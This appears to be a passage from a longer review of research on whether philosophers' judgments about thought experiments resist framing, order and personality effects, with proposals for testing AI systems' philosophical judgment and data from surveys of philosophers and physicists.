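Compatibilism is the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. In several studies of ordinary people, extraverts tended to be more sympathetic to compatibilism than introverts. In 2011, Eric Schulz, Edward Cokely and Adam Feltz tested whether knowing the philosophical debate weakens this link.

A group of German participants took a standard personality questionnaire, then read a story about a world in which earlier causes determine everything and said whether people in that world had free will. A test of ten true-or-false statements, rather than job titles, measured their expertise. One false statement was that the classical trolley problem concerns two trains on a collision course. Participants gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and got nothing for saying they didn't know, so guessing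 would earn zero on average.

Scores on the knowledge test accounted for 9 percent of the variation in people's answers about free will, and people who knew more were less inclined toward compatibilism. Warmth, a component of extraversion, accounted for about another 5 percent. The figure for extraversion in ordinary people is about 4 percent, so knowledge of the debate didn't seem to weaken the link. The link is loose, however, since at 5 percent, someone warmer than average has roughly a 57 percent chance of being more compatibilist than average, compared with about 43 percent for someone cooler than average.

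The sample was small and may have included few specialists. When the researchers tried out the knowledge test on 44 philosophy graduate students, the average score was only 2.9 out of 10, so a participant could know more than most philosophy students and still be far from an expert. The researchers also couldn't assign personalities at random. Warm people may differ from others in upbringing or religion, and one of those could explain the difference in their answers. Still, the truth about free will can't depend on how sociable someone is, so if personality does shape the answers of people who know the subject, some of them hold their view for a reason unrelated to its truth.

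### Better with words, but no less biased

Philosophers work closely with the meanings of words, so they might be expected to do especially well on tests of language. Eugen Fischer, Paul Engelhardt and Aurélie Herbelot studied a bias that affects words with one dominant meaning and other, less common ones. "See" usually refers to eyesight, which implies that the thing seen is in front of the viewer. Even when "see" clearly means "understand," that implication can linger and influence what the reader concludes. A reader of Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* gave the example "Jack sees the problems behind him," which sounds odd only to someone still thinking of eyesight.

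Fischer and his colleagues compared professional philosophers with psychology undergraduates. The philosophers were better at suppressing associations that didn't fit the context, a skill that should protect them from this bias. But they were no less prone to it, and their judgments weren't appreciably more accurate. Fischer and his colleagues say the conditions that produce the bias are common in philosophy, where writers often use an ordinary word in an unusual sense to describe an unusual case.

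The comparison group was younger and less educated than the philosophers, so the difference in language skill may not come from studying philosophy. The imbalance makes the result on the bias more striking, because the philosophers were better educated and more skilled with language, yet did no better at avoiding it. The researchers inferred that skill with words is unlikely to protect philosophers from any other cognitive bias, because this is the one it should help with most. One bias is too little evidence for that conclusion, but the result does show that a skill can improve without improving the judgments that depend on it.

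Other evidence suggests that philosophers are better at evaluating arguments. In case studies published in 1991, the psychologist Deanna Kuhn found that philosophy graduate students assessed arguments and evidence better than experts in other fields, such as teachers and parole officers. Kuhn studied only five philosophy students, however, so the finding needs other support. It gets some from Prinzing and Vazquez, who attribute an improvement in law school admission scores to philosophy courses.

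### How many verdicts change

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects, in which irrelevant factors change people's verdicts, make moral intuitions so unreliable that nobody should believe them without a supporting argument. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, objected that Sinnott-Armstrong had never estimated how often framing changes a verdict, and tried to estimate this from published experiments.

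Demaree-Cotton treated the gap between two groups as the share of people whose verdict depends on the frame (a term she uses for order as well as wording). For example, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron asked people about a man who lies to sell a defective car. Among people who read the version about a stranger first, 88 percent rated the lie as worse if the buyer was a friend, compared with 66 percent of those who read the version about a friend first. From this 22-point gap, Demaree-Cotton inferred that 22 percent of people would have answered differently in the other order and 78 percent would not. Across thirty statistically significant effects, she found that an average of 80 percent of verdicts would have stayed the same.

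But such a gap shows only the smallest number of people who could have switched. Suppose that 60 percent of people approve of an act under one wording and 45 percent approve under another. At least 15 people in 100 would answer differently if the wording changed, so at most 85 would not. But there may also be people who approve only under the *second* wording. If there are *c* of them in every 100, then 15 + *c* must approve only under the first, because the totals have to differ by 15. The number who switch is therefore 15 + 2*c*. Since only 40 in 100 disapprove under the first wording, *c* can't exceed 40, and the number who switch can be anything from 15 to 95. Each column here would produce the same experimental result:

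| Out of 100 people | Fewest switch | In between | Most switch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approve under both wordings | 45 | 25 | 5 |
| Approve only under the first | 15 | 35 | 55 |
| Approve only under the second | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Approve under neither | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| **Would switch** | **15** | **55** | **95** |

Demaree-Cotton's estimate of 80 percent is therefore the highest figure her data allow for the effects she averaged. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar objection, that a gap between groups is not the chance that a frame determined a randomly chosen person's judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong, who is on the other side of the dispute, co-wrote the paper, but the objection is correct.

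However, the true figure is probably much closer to 15 than to 95. Near the top of the range, 40 people in 100 would have to approve of an act only under the wording that makes most people like it less, and it is hard to see why so many would. Some people do answer the same question differently on different days, which would produce switches in both directions, but the wording doesn't cause those switches.

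If 20 percent of people switch their verdict when the wording changes, framing makes only about 10 percent of verdicts wrong, because each person who switches is wrong under only one of the two wordings. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of a belief too unreliable to hold was one with a 45 percent probability of error, and framing alone would produce that rate only if 90 percent of people switched. This comparison favors Demaree-Cotton more than the one she made, between his 45 percent and the 20 percent who switch. But framing is only one source of error, and someone could reasonably want a much lower error rate for a decision about whether to kill a person.

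### The published effects are probably too large

Demaree-Cotton left out experiments that asked people what they would choose rather than which choice was right, and she averaged only the statistically significant effects. In a much more thorough analysis, McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description of a moral problem with an equivalent negative one. In experiments where each person saw only one description, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations.

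If half of all people approve of an act on average, an effect of that size means that about 60 percent approve under one description and 40 percent under the other. That 20-point gap equals Demaree-Cotton's average. McDonald and her colleagues say that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests, but they disagree with her mostly about what such a gap implies rather than its size.

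The gap in the published experiments is probably bigger than the real one. Journals prefer to publish significant results, so small studies tend to be published only if they find a large effect. McDonald and her colleagues found signs of this, including a suspicious cluster of results right at the threshold of statistical significance. They estimated that 93 effects were missing, filled them in, and recalculated the average as 0.22 standard deviations. That corresponds to about 54 percent approving under one description and 46 percent under the other, a gap of roughly 9 points. The correction is uncertain, because small studies might really produce larger effects, for example by using more vivid stories.

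Effects were slightly larger for life-and-death stories than for other stories, and for students than for non-students, but neither difference was significant. Effects also varied widely around the average. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study showed a 47-point gap on their first disaster problem, more than twice the uncorrected average. The corrected figure of 9 points could therefore be much too low for an unfamiliar gamble with many lives.

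Several irrelevant factors can also be present at once, since a philosopher reads about a new case in some order, in some wording, and with some set of alternatives. If each of these three factors independently determined 20 percent of verdicts, only about half (0.8³ = 0.51) would be unaffected by any of them. At 9 percent each, about three-quarters would be. Demaree-Cotton raised this worry herself and noted that nobody had studied how such factors combine. They could all affect the same wavering people, or they could cancel each other out.

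Joshua Knobe, one of the founders of experimental philosophy, argues that judgments about cases are mostly stable. Most of the figures here fit this view, as does the finding that the order of the cases shifts verdicts on pulling the lever but hardly affects verdicts on pushing the man. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside ethics in which framing effects shrink or disappear when people hold strong opinions or have a personal stake. She therefore expects everyday moral judgments to be steadier than verdicts on strange dilemmas, though she acknowledges that this still needs to be tested.

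The philosopher Joshua May has likewise argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) disputed his estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* and argued that framing would cast doubt on moral beliefs even if he were right. Part of this second claim is hard to deny. If a tenth of someone's moral beliefs depend on wording and she can't tell which tenth, she has some reason to doubt all of them. But a small reason for doubt doesn't oblige her to give them up, though philosophers tend to rely on hard cases, where the effects are largest.

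Questioning the same people twice, as Rini proposed, would show who switches, but researchers rarely do it. Only 19 of the 109 articles that McDonald and her colleagues collected used the same participants for both descriptions. This method can hide an effect, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent.

### What this implies for AI

"Philosophical ability" seems to be several abilities. Philosophers know more about the arguments, are probably better at evaluating them, and are better at ignoring a word's associations. They may be less affected by whether someone describes an act as saving or killing. Adding extra options or changing how a gamble is described seems to sway them about as much as it sways other people. Horvath and Wiegmann concluded that nobody could have predicted by reflection alone which effects philosophers would resist.

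AI developers should therefore test each of these abilities separately. A philosophy exam mostly measures knowledge, and in the free will study, people with more knowledge had different opinions on average, but the link between their opinions and personality was the same. Combining several tests into one score would also hide weaknesses, because a system that is easily swayed by wording could still score well if it had an excellent memory for the literature.

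The free will study suggests a test that researchers can't run on people. Developers can make an AI system's manner warmer or cooler, so they could create two versions that differ only in warmth and ask both about free will. If the warmer one is more sympathetic to compatibilism, its manner has influenced its philosophical opinions, and the developers can rule out explanations that remain open for people, such as upbringing.

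Developers can also vary the wording of cases across separate conversations and count how many verdicts switch in each direction, which the experiments on people mostly couldn't show. They should repeat each case with identical wording too, because many systems give varying answers to the same question. If a system changes its verdict on 12 percent of cases when the wording stays the same and on 15 percent when the wording changes, the wording is responsible for only a small part of its inconsistency.

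## The expertise defense and the replies to it

Many of the experiments that first cast doubt on case judgments used American undergraduates with no training in philosophy. In one, students read about Mr. Truetemp, who doesn't know that his brain is wired so that his beliefs about the temperature are always correct. He believes, correctly, that it is 71 degrees. Students were less likely to say that he *knows* this if they had just read a clear example of knowledge than if they had just read a clear example of someone not knowing. Critics concluded that philosophers shouldn't rely on their own verdicts about such cases. The most popular reply is that undergraduates are the wrong people to test.

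### Who has to prove what

This reply, the expertise defense, runs as follows:

1. Irrelevant factors distort lay people's case judgments.
2. Philosophers have years of training in judging such cases.
3. In other fields, such as law and physics, training protects people from beginners' mistakes.
4. So we can trust philosophers' case judgments, even if we can't trust lay people's.

Step 3 shows at most that training *can* protect people, so step 4 doesn't follow from the other steps. Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher and perhaps the defense's best-known advocate, made a more careful claim in 2011. He pointed out that nobody expects physicists to suspend their research because untrained undergraduates are bad at laboratory experiments. He argued that we can't infer how trained people perform a task characteristic of their discipline from how untrained people perform it, unless we have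 specific evidence that the training makes no substantial difference. Mizrahi quotes this passage in *Three Arguments against the Expertise Defense* to attack it. Williamson also thought we should presume that professional philosophers are considerably better at thought experiments than lay people, which puts the burden of proof on the critics.

Williamson is right that evidence about undergraduates doesn't show that philosophers are unreliable, but it doesn't show that they are reliable either. Similarly, if doctors had tested a drug only on children and it had failed, they couldn't conclude that it fails in adults, but they also couldn't prescribe it to adults as a proven treatment.

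Nado observes in *Philosophical expertise* that much of the debate has been about which side must provide evidence. There may be no good rule for deciding this. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong looks for one in the law and concludes that rules based on the form of a claim, on degrees of belief or on consequences do not help. The question also matters less than it did in 2011, because researchers have since tested many more philosophers.

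### Why feedback matters

Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, had already criticized the comparison with other fields. They reviewed psychological research on expertise and found that it develops reliably in fields like meteorology, livestock judging and chess, where people judge many cases and soon find out whether they were right. But a philosopher who decides that Mr. Truetemp doesn't know the temperature never finds out whether that judgment is correct.

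Weinberg and his colleagues also considered whether philosophers might gain expertise by mastering theories, as physicists do. But physicists agree on the theories they use to solve standard problems, while philosophers mostly use case judgments to decide between disputed theories. Weinberg and his colleagues also saw no good reason to believe that practice with hypothetical cases protects philosophers' judgments.

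Step 3 of the defense is therefore true of some fields and false of others. In *On the Limitations and Criticism of Experimental Philosophy*, Bach mostly defends traditional philosophy but acknowledges that credentialed experts in finance, clinical psychology, criminal justice and political forecasting often do no better than novices or statistical formulas. A profession's long training is not enough reason to assume that its members have good judgment.

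Williamson replied that three things help produce expertise: repeated practice with fast and accurate feedback, breaking a task into smaller ones, and using external aids to decide. He thought philosophical training had "about two and a half" of them. The missing half is presumably feedback, since philosophers get plenty of criticism from teachers and colleagues, but it mainly tells them whether those people agree with them. If a philosopher's teachers give the right verdict on 70 cases in 100 and she learns to match them perfectly, she will also be right on 70, however long she practices. A chess student can surpass his teacher because he can also learn from the results of his games.

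Bach objects that the research on feedback mostly concerns people who make predictions, follow rules or choose treatments, whereas philosophers try to explain things and to unify what they know. He cites studies in which experts who got little feedback were still better than novices at seeing deep similarities between situations, working through imagined scenarios and grasping the importance of unusual events. Philosophers may well have these skills. But someone can see how two cases resemble each other and still judge both wrongly, so these studies are better evidence that philosophers analyze cases well than that they judge them correctly.

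### What a direct test must show

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann call such arguments indirect because they draw conclusions about philosophers from research on people in other fields. They prefer direct tests, which compare the verdicts of philosophers and lay people on the same cases. They say that defending philosophers this way requires showing that the two groups' verdicts differ significantly, that the philosophers' verdicts are better, and that the philosophers' verdicts agree with the consensus in the field.

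The third requirement is needed because the expertise defense is supposed to protect the theories that philosophers have already built on particular verdicts. A good judge can disagree with a consensus, but if specialists judged cases very well and contradicted the textbook verdicts, those theories would lose their support.

Horvath and Wiegmann tested epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) and lay people on a kind of case that philosophers use to choose between theories. In this kind of case, someone looks at a real barn without realizing that fake barns surround it. Textbooks say that she doesn't know she is looking at a barn, because she could so easily have been looking at a fake. Yet on average, both groups judged that people in such cases do have knowledge. The epistemologists did much better than the lay people on a case that the researchers had included as a clear example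 of not knowing. Only 3.8 percent of the epistemologists agreed that a girl knew the outcome of a coin flip, compared with 33.8 percent of the lay people.

### Masters and the merely immune

Horvath later distinguished two senses of expertise in judging cases. Masters judge cases far better than lay people across the whole field. People who are merely immune may start from much the same judgments as everyone else, but irrelevant factors affect them less.

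Philosophers differ from lay people much less than chess masters differ from amateurs. Horvath calculates that a typical international master in chess, rated 2400, would beat a club player rated 1800 in about 97 percent of games and lose fewer than 1 percent. The gap was much smaller when philosophers and lay people considered a thought experiment by the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined that Kurt Gödel had stolen his famous theorem from an unknown man named Schmidt. Kripke thought the name "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel and not to Schmidt, even though most people know of Gödel only as the man who proved the theorem. In a 2012 study by Edouard Machery, 84 percent of philosophers of language gave answers that fit Kripke's view, compared with 77 percent of lay people. In another study, philosophers and lay people differed significantly on only three of six thought experiments from outside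 ethics.

However, a small gap doesn't prove that philosophers lack mastery. If 77 percent of lay people give the right answer, philosophers can be at most 23 points ahead. A larger gap is possible only on cases that lay people usually get wrong, and we can't identify those cases without an answer key.

Some gaps between philosophers and other people are larger. In 1963, Edmund Gettier described a man named Smith who has strong evidence that his friend Jones owns a Ford. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is therefore true and he has good reasons for it, but Gettier said he doesn't *know* it, and most philosophers agree. Bach cites a 2020 study by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, which found that lay people and academics in other subjects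 were considerably more likely than philosophers to say that people in such cases have knowledge. Bach takes this as evidence of expertise, but it shows only that philosophers judge differently. Starmans and Friedman worried that philosophers may have learned the approved answer, and their data can't rule that out.

To count philosophers as immune, Horvath requires that they be substantially more resistant than lay people to irrelevant factors, on a wide range of cases in their own fields. The experiments on order and framing don't come close to showing this. He also doubts that immunity can develop without mastery. In a 2008 study, the order of problems affected chess masters but not grandmasters, who are stronger. Philosophers also get no training in resisting order and framing effects, which they hardly discussed before the experiments.

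Horvath concludes that expertise in case judgments is "largely a myth". The evidence for this is strongest in ethics, because researchers have tested philosophers less on questions about knowledge, mind and language. The word "largely" matters because philosophers may have resisted one of the five effects that he and Wiegmann tested. If Horvath is right, philosophers can't assume that expertise generally protects their judgments, but they could still have smaller advantages that tests demonstrate.

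### Reliable despite bias

Mizrahi draws a much stronger conclusion. He argues that a judgment is reliable only if irrelevant factors don't affect it, so intuitive judgments about cases aren't reliable, whoever makes them. His example is a Manchester United fan who stops admiring Cristiano Ronaldo's free kicks after Ronaldo moves to Real Madrid. That fan is a poor judge of free kicks. But Mizrahi's principle would also make chess masters unreliable, because the order of problems affects their judgment too. Chess masters almost never lose to club players, so a person's judgment can be excellent even if irrelevant factors distort it slightly.

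Buckwalter (2016), in *Intuition Fail*, suggests that the experimental results may even fit the idea that philosophers are experts. Experts in many fields predictably do badly outside their specialty, make poor predictions, overlook details and show biases, sometimes more than novices do. So a philosopher who shows a framing effect may be failing as other experts do. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a single bias as proof that philosophers lack expertise, but it gives no positive support to the expertise defense, because people without expertise show the same biases. Philosophers also can't point to anything like a chess master's wins as evidence that they are experts.

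*The Expertise Defense and Experimental Philosophy of Free Will* tries to supply something similar. It argues that philosophers understand the cases better than lay people do, though they may be just as biased. In a 2005 experiment, undergraduates read about a supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. Twenty years before a man named Jeremy is born, it correctly predicts the minute at which he will rob a bank. Of the students, 83 percent said that Jeremy was blameworthy, which many philosophers would count as support for compatibilism. But later research suggests that most people without training misunderstand determinism, the idea that earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Someone who believes that Jeremy could still have surprised the computer is not judging whether people can be blameworthy if determinism is true.

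Philosophers' most secure advantage is probably that they understand the questions better than lay people do. But this can't explain why philosophers who understand determinism equally well still disagree about free will. It also doesn't help much with trolley problems, which lay people seem to understand without difficulty.

### Several kinds of expertise

Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, think both sides have asked too broad a question. The debate usually treats philosophical expertise as a single set of general skills that most philosophers share and can apply to any topic. Egler and Ross propose instead that some philosophers do some tasks better than lay people, and that this protects them from particular mistakes.

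One of their reasons is that case judgments don't all come from the same mental process. To decide what someone in a story knows, people seem to use the same abilities that they use to work out what others are thinking. These abilities suffer from the "curse of knowledge", a tendency to judge other people as if they shared our information. When a story mentions a way in which a character could be mistaken, readers become less willing to say that she knows, perhaps because they judge her as though she had also thought of the possibility and ignored it. Verdicts against sacrificing one person to save several seem to depend more on an emotional reaction, so training that corrected the curse of knowledge might not correct errors in those verdicts.

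Egler and Ross's approach fits the experiments, in which philosophers did better than lay people on some tasks but not on others. They also argue that existing research supports at least one limited version of the expertise defense. The weakness of their position is that hardly any single result could refute it, because philosophers who fail at one task may still be experts at others. It becomes useful only when someone names a task and a mistake in advance and then tests whether philosophers make that mistake. Philosophers can't use it to defend a verdict that nobody has tested.

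### Philosophers who say they don't use intuitions

Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen defend philosophy without relying on expertise in judging cases. In *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, Cappelen says that philosophers don't characteristically rely on intuitions as evidence. He and Deutsch studied the texts that introduced famous thought experiments and concluded that the philosophers who wrote them argued for their verdicts. If they are right, order effects on verdicts given without argument tell us little about philosophy, because philosophers don't rest their theories on such verdicts.

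Horvath accepts much of this and uses Gettier's paper as an example. Gettier says that Smith's belief is true "by the sheerest coincidence", and Horvath reads this as a reason to deny that Smith has knowledge. Gettier doesn't say that readers will find this verdict intuitive. Philosophers still cite that kind of luck as the main explanation of why Smith doesn't know.

Some philosophers do say that they rely on intuitions. Horvath names Laurence BonJour, who writes about knowledge, and Frances Kamm, who writes about ethics. In a survey that Bach mentions, 23.5 percent of professional philosophers called intuitions essential to philosophical justification, and about half called them useful. The survey doesn't settle whether philosophers rely on intuitions, because people can be wrong about their own methods. But Deutsch and Cappelen studied only a selection of famous papers, and nobody has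 counted how often philosophers in general argue for their verdicts.

A harder question is where the arguments get their premises. Gettier's reason works only if a belief that is true by coincidence isn't knowledge, and he doesn't argue for that. Several critics say that this premise must rest on intuition too. Horvath replies that the critics have then given up their original claim, because the premise is a general principle and experimenters have tested hardly any of those. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the order of cases affects support for general principles, and their results were mixed. Intuitions about general principles may be more reliable than verdicts on cases, but we don't yet have good evidence that they are.

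Arguments also have to affect what people believe, or else they may be justifications that philosophers invent after reaching a verdict. In 2017, Tomasz Wysocki gave people a story about someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock, along with an argument that this person knows the time or an argument that he doesn't. Neither had a significant effect on their verdicts. Horvath and Wiegmann got the same result when they repeated the experiment. But Wysocki's argument for knowledge was poor, since it appealed only to the belief's practical usefulness. When they added a better one, people who read it gave clearly different verdicts from people who read the argument against knowledge. In a second experiment, they presented arguments about three cases as conversations between friends, which also influenced people's verdicts.

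Arguments can therefore change verdicts, but this doesn't mean that philosophers reach their verdicts by argument. Telling philosophers to consider both sides didn't reduce order effects, and people tend to find arguments for the side they already favor. If arguments do correct distorted verdicts, they may have to come from other people.

### Correction by other philosophers

Bach describes three levels of judging a case: a snap judgment, private reflection, and then years of discussion among specialists. His example is Swampman, a perfect copy of a human being that comes into existence by chance. Someone's snap judgment may be that Swampman has meaningful thoughts, since he talks and acts like anyone else. On reflection, she may compare him to twigs that the wind has blown into the letters H-E-L-P, which aren't a request for help. She then reads other philosophers' papers, presents her own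 and answers their objections. What she learns also changes her later snap judgments.

Bach thinks a questionnaire captures only the first level and perhaps a little of the second. He adds that the studies screened philosophers by their degrees and specialties, which doesn't ensure that they were good at weighing explanations. Only a minority of philosophers may have this skill, but if nobody can identify them without already knowing the right answers, nobody can test whether the skill protects them.

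The point about discussion is stronger. The series of posts *Forming Impressions* describes much of philosophy as people talking each other into what they consider better intuitions, which doesn't require anyone to be a recognized expert. No experiment on order and framing followed philosophers through a process like this, so the experiments neither refute nor support Bach's claim.

Discussion should help more when philosophers don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose nine philosophers judge a case independently, each with a 60 percent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 73 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time. Nine people who learned about the trolley problem from the same paper will have met the cases in the same order, and they may find nothing to disagree about. If half of them had met the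 cases in the opposite order, some would disagree, and they could ask why.

Discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons. Bach himself quotes the philosopher William Lycan, who attributes consensus in philosophy mostly to fashion and careerism rather than to accumulated argument. Social correction is a good explanation of how philosophers could do better together than their individual verdicts suggest, but we don't yet know how much better they do.

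### Judging an AI system by its arguments

If philosophers' skill lies mainly in argument and mutual criticism, then single verdicts are the wrong way to measure an AI system's philosophical ability. A system's verdicts on trolley problems might change with the order in which the cases are presented, yet the system could still be excellent at finding the weak premise in a paper. Another system might give stable verdicts because it repeats the most common answer in its training data, and be useless in a discussion.

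A better test would ask a system to defend its verdict, then give it either a strong objection or a weak one, stated with equal confidence. A good philosopher should change her mind more often after the strong one. If a system changes its answer after 60 percent of strong objections and 55 percent of weak ones, it is mostly yielding to pressure. If it changes its answer after 5 percent of each, it is ignoring nearly all objections, including strong ones. Developers would need people to decide which objections are strong, but they could start with clear cases, such as objections that rest on a plain logical mistake.

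They could also test whether discussion corrects distorted verdicts, which researchers have not tested in philosophers. Several copies of a system could read the same cases in different orders, give their verdicts and then argue. If their final verdicts no longer depend on the order in which each copy read the cases, the discussion has removed that distortion. Copies of one system probably share many other mistakes, though, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. Critics with different training, including people, would be more likely to notice those mistakes.

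Tests of single verdicts still matter because many users will ask a question once and accept the answer, without raising objections or seeking a second opinion. These tests measure the quality of the answers those users get, even if they provide little evidence of how good the system could be at philosophy.

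## Disagreement among able and trained people

Years of discussion among specialists may correct mistakes that individual philosophers make. If it did so reliably, philosophers who know the same arguments should mostly agree about them. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed other philosophers in 2009 and 2020, and both times found deep divisions on central questions.

### What philosophers believe

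For the 2020 survey, described by Bourget and Chalmers (2023) in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, they invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them at universities in English-speaking countries. Of these, 1,785 (23 percent) completed it. Everyone answered 40 main questions and at least 10 more specialized ones. They could accept an answer or merely lean toward it, endorse several answers at once, or say that they were undecided. These are the results for five of the main questions, counting "accept" and "lean toward" together:

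| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does a world exist outside our minds, and can we know about it? | Yes, 80%; only minds and ideas exist, 7%; we can't know, 5% |
| Does God exist? | No, 67%; yes, 19% |
| Do people have free will? | Yes, even if earlier causes determine everything, 59%; yes, but only because they don't, 19%; no, 11% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 52%; no, 32% |
| Which ethical theory is right? | Virtue ethics, 25%; consequentialism, 21%; deontology, 20% |

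Virtue ethics starts from good character, consequentialism from the results of actions, and deontology from duties and rights. The figures for ethics include only people who chose a single theory.

Philosophers who didn't answer the survey may think differently from those who did. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology, for example, were about one and a half times as common among the respondents as among the people invited. When Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers to correct for specialty and gender, few percentages changed by more than three points.

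They also checked whether the order of the questions mattered. Among philosophers who gave a definite answer, about 78 percent of those who had already answered the question about pushing the man approved of pulling the lever in the trolley problem, compared with 89 percent of those who hadn't. (One summary table swaps these two figures, but the text and a more detailed breakdown agree on the direction.) This confirms Schwitzgebel and Cushman's main finding in a much larger sample. But none of nine other pairs of related questions produced a significant order effect, so order probably explains little of the disagreement about general theories.

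### Newcomb's problem

A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a very reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

People who take both boxes argue that the million is already there or it isn't, and that taking both gets you $1,000 more either way. People who take one box argue that you should expect to do better by taking one. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, those who take one box get $990,000 on average, while those who take both get $11,000 (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000). By this reasoning, you should take one box even if the predictor is right just 50.1 percent of the time. The two sides disagree about whether a rational choice is one that causes good results or one that is good evidence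 of them. In *Newcomb's Problem*, Spencer suggests that realistic versions of the puzzle might arise in monetary policy and elections.

About 40 percent of the survey's respondents skipped the question or said they didn't know the problem well enough. Of the rest, 39 percent took both boxes, 31 percent took one, and 30 percent gave some other answer. Decision theorists, who study rational choice, were less divided. According to the post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73 percent of the 48 who answered took both boxes and 21 percent took one.

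People with more philosophical training seem more likely to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that, in the 2009 survey, 40 philosophy undergraduates took one box and 35 took both, while 198 faculty members took one and 292 took both. We would expect this if taking both boxes is correct and philosophy teaches good judgment, but if taking one box is correct, philosophical training makes people worse at this problem.

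Training may not be the cause, because people choose their specialties. In the 2020 survey, 78 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion who took a side believed in God, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. Their studies may have convinced them, but it seems more likely that religious people are drawn to the subject. Bourget and Chalmers say their data can't show the direction of influence, or whether specialists are more often right.

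### How many must be wrong

Disagreement by itself sets a limit on how many philosophers can be right. Suppose that everyone gives one of several answers that exclude each other, and that the shares giving each answer are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. At most one answer is correct. The share of people who are right is therefore the share who gave that answer, or zero if nobody did, so

share who are right ≤ the largest of *s*₁, *s*₂, …

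On Newcomb's problem, 418 philosophers took both boxes and 334 took one, so even if the larger camp is right, 44 percent of those who chose are wrong. By the same calculation, at least 13 percent are wrong about the external world, 22 percent about God, 34 percent about free will, 38 percent about the mind and 62 percent about ethical theory. On average, at least 36 percent of the answers to these six questions are wrong, well above the 10 percent or so that framing effects seem to account for. The real figure could be much higher, since the largest camp may be wrong too.

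This limit doesn't apply to philosophical opinions in general, because the survey asked about live disputes. Bourget and Chalmers looked for questions that suited a multiple-choice format and were familiar to at least half of the people invited, and a question that everyone answered alike would have been little use. The results therefore probably understate how much philosophers agree. Even in this survey, 95 percent said that some adult humans are conscious.

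The limit also fails if people who seem to disagree are using a word differently. One philosopher may say that we have free will, meaning that we often act on our own reasons, while another says that we don't, meaning that we couldn't have acted otherwise. Both could be right. In the survey, 35 percent said that someone would survive if a machine destroyed her body and made an exact copy from new matter, and 40 percent said that she wouldn't. Some people on opposite sides probably agree about everything that would happen and differ only about whether to call it survival. The disagreement over Newcomb's problem is harder to explain this way, because the two sides would make different choices.

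Some questions may have no correct answer. If nothing makes one ethical theory truer than another, nobody who picked one is right. The limit still holds, but the disagreement is then a failure of judgment only about whether the question had an answer. People can also be wrong without reasoning badly. In the survey, 70 percent said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

### Physicists on quantum mechanics

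Quantum physicists have demanding technical training and agree on how to calculate experimental results, yet they disagree about what the theory means. In 2025, the journal Nature e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics. Gibney (2025) reports in *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* that more than 1,100 replied. The most popular view, with 36 percent, was the Copenhagen interpretation, roughly the idea that a particle has no definite properties until someone measures it. Another 15 percent chose the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe. Seven percent chose the physicist David Bohm's theory, a hidden-variable theory of the kind physicists long thought von Neumann had ruled out.

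In a survey of physicists, 45 percent said there is a boundary between the quantum world and the ordinary one, and 45 percent said there is not. At least half of those who took a side must be wrong, unless they understood "boundary" differently. At a conference for the hundredth anniversary of quantum mechanics, Anton Zeilinger said that there is no quantum world, and Alain Aspect, who shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics with him, disagreed.

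Some of this disagreement may reflect a lack of interest in the question. Many of the physicists gave follow-up answers that didn't fit the interpretation they had chosen, and the theoretical physicist Renato Renner took this as a sign that they use quantum mechanics without thinking much about what it means. Researchers who had worked on its foundations or philosophy were also much less likely to choose Copenhagen (20 percent). But working on foundations doesn't seem to produce agreement. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists' Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) describes a poll by Zeilinger and two colleagues of 33 people at a 2011 conference on the subject, whose opinions diverged just as widely. Younger physicists don't seem to be settling on one view either, since CERN Courier reports a diversity of opinion in every generation.

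The main interpretations mostly predict the same experimental results, so physicists can't test them against each other as they do other theories. Experiments can expose a physicist's mistakes in calculation, but not her mistakes about what the calculation describes. Perhaps for this reason, only 24 percent of respondents thought that their favored interpretation was correct, and the others called it merely adequate or useful in some circumstances. The exact percentages are unreliable because only about 7 percent of those surveyed responded, and physicists who care about the question were probably more likely to answer. But if physicists agreed, only a very strange pattern of replies would make them look this divided.

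### What predicts a philosopher's views

If able people disagree because some reason better than others, measures of reasoning should predict their opinions, whereas personality should predict them if the cause is temperament, as the philosopher William James believed. In *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson (2021) asked 314 professional philosophers the 30 questions from the 2009 survey, along with questions about their personality, well-being, interest in numbers and life experiences.

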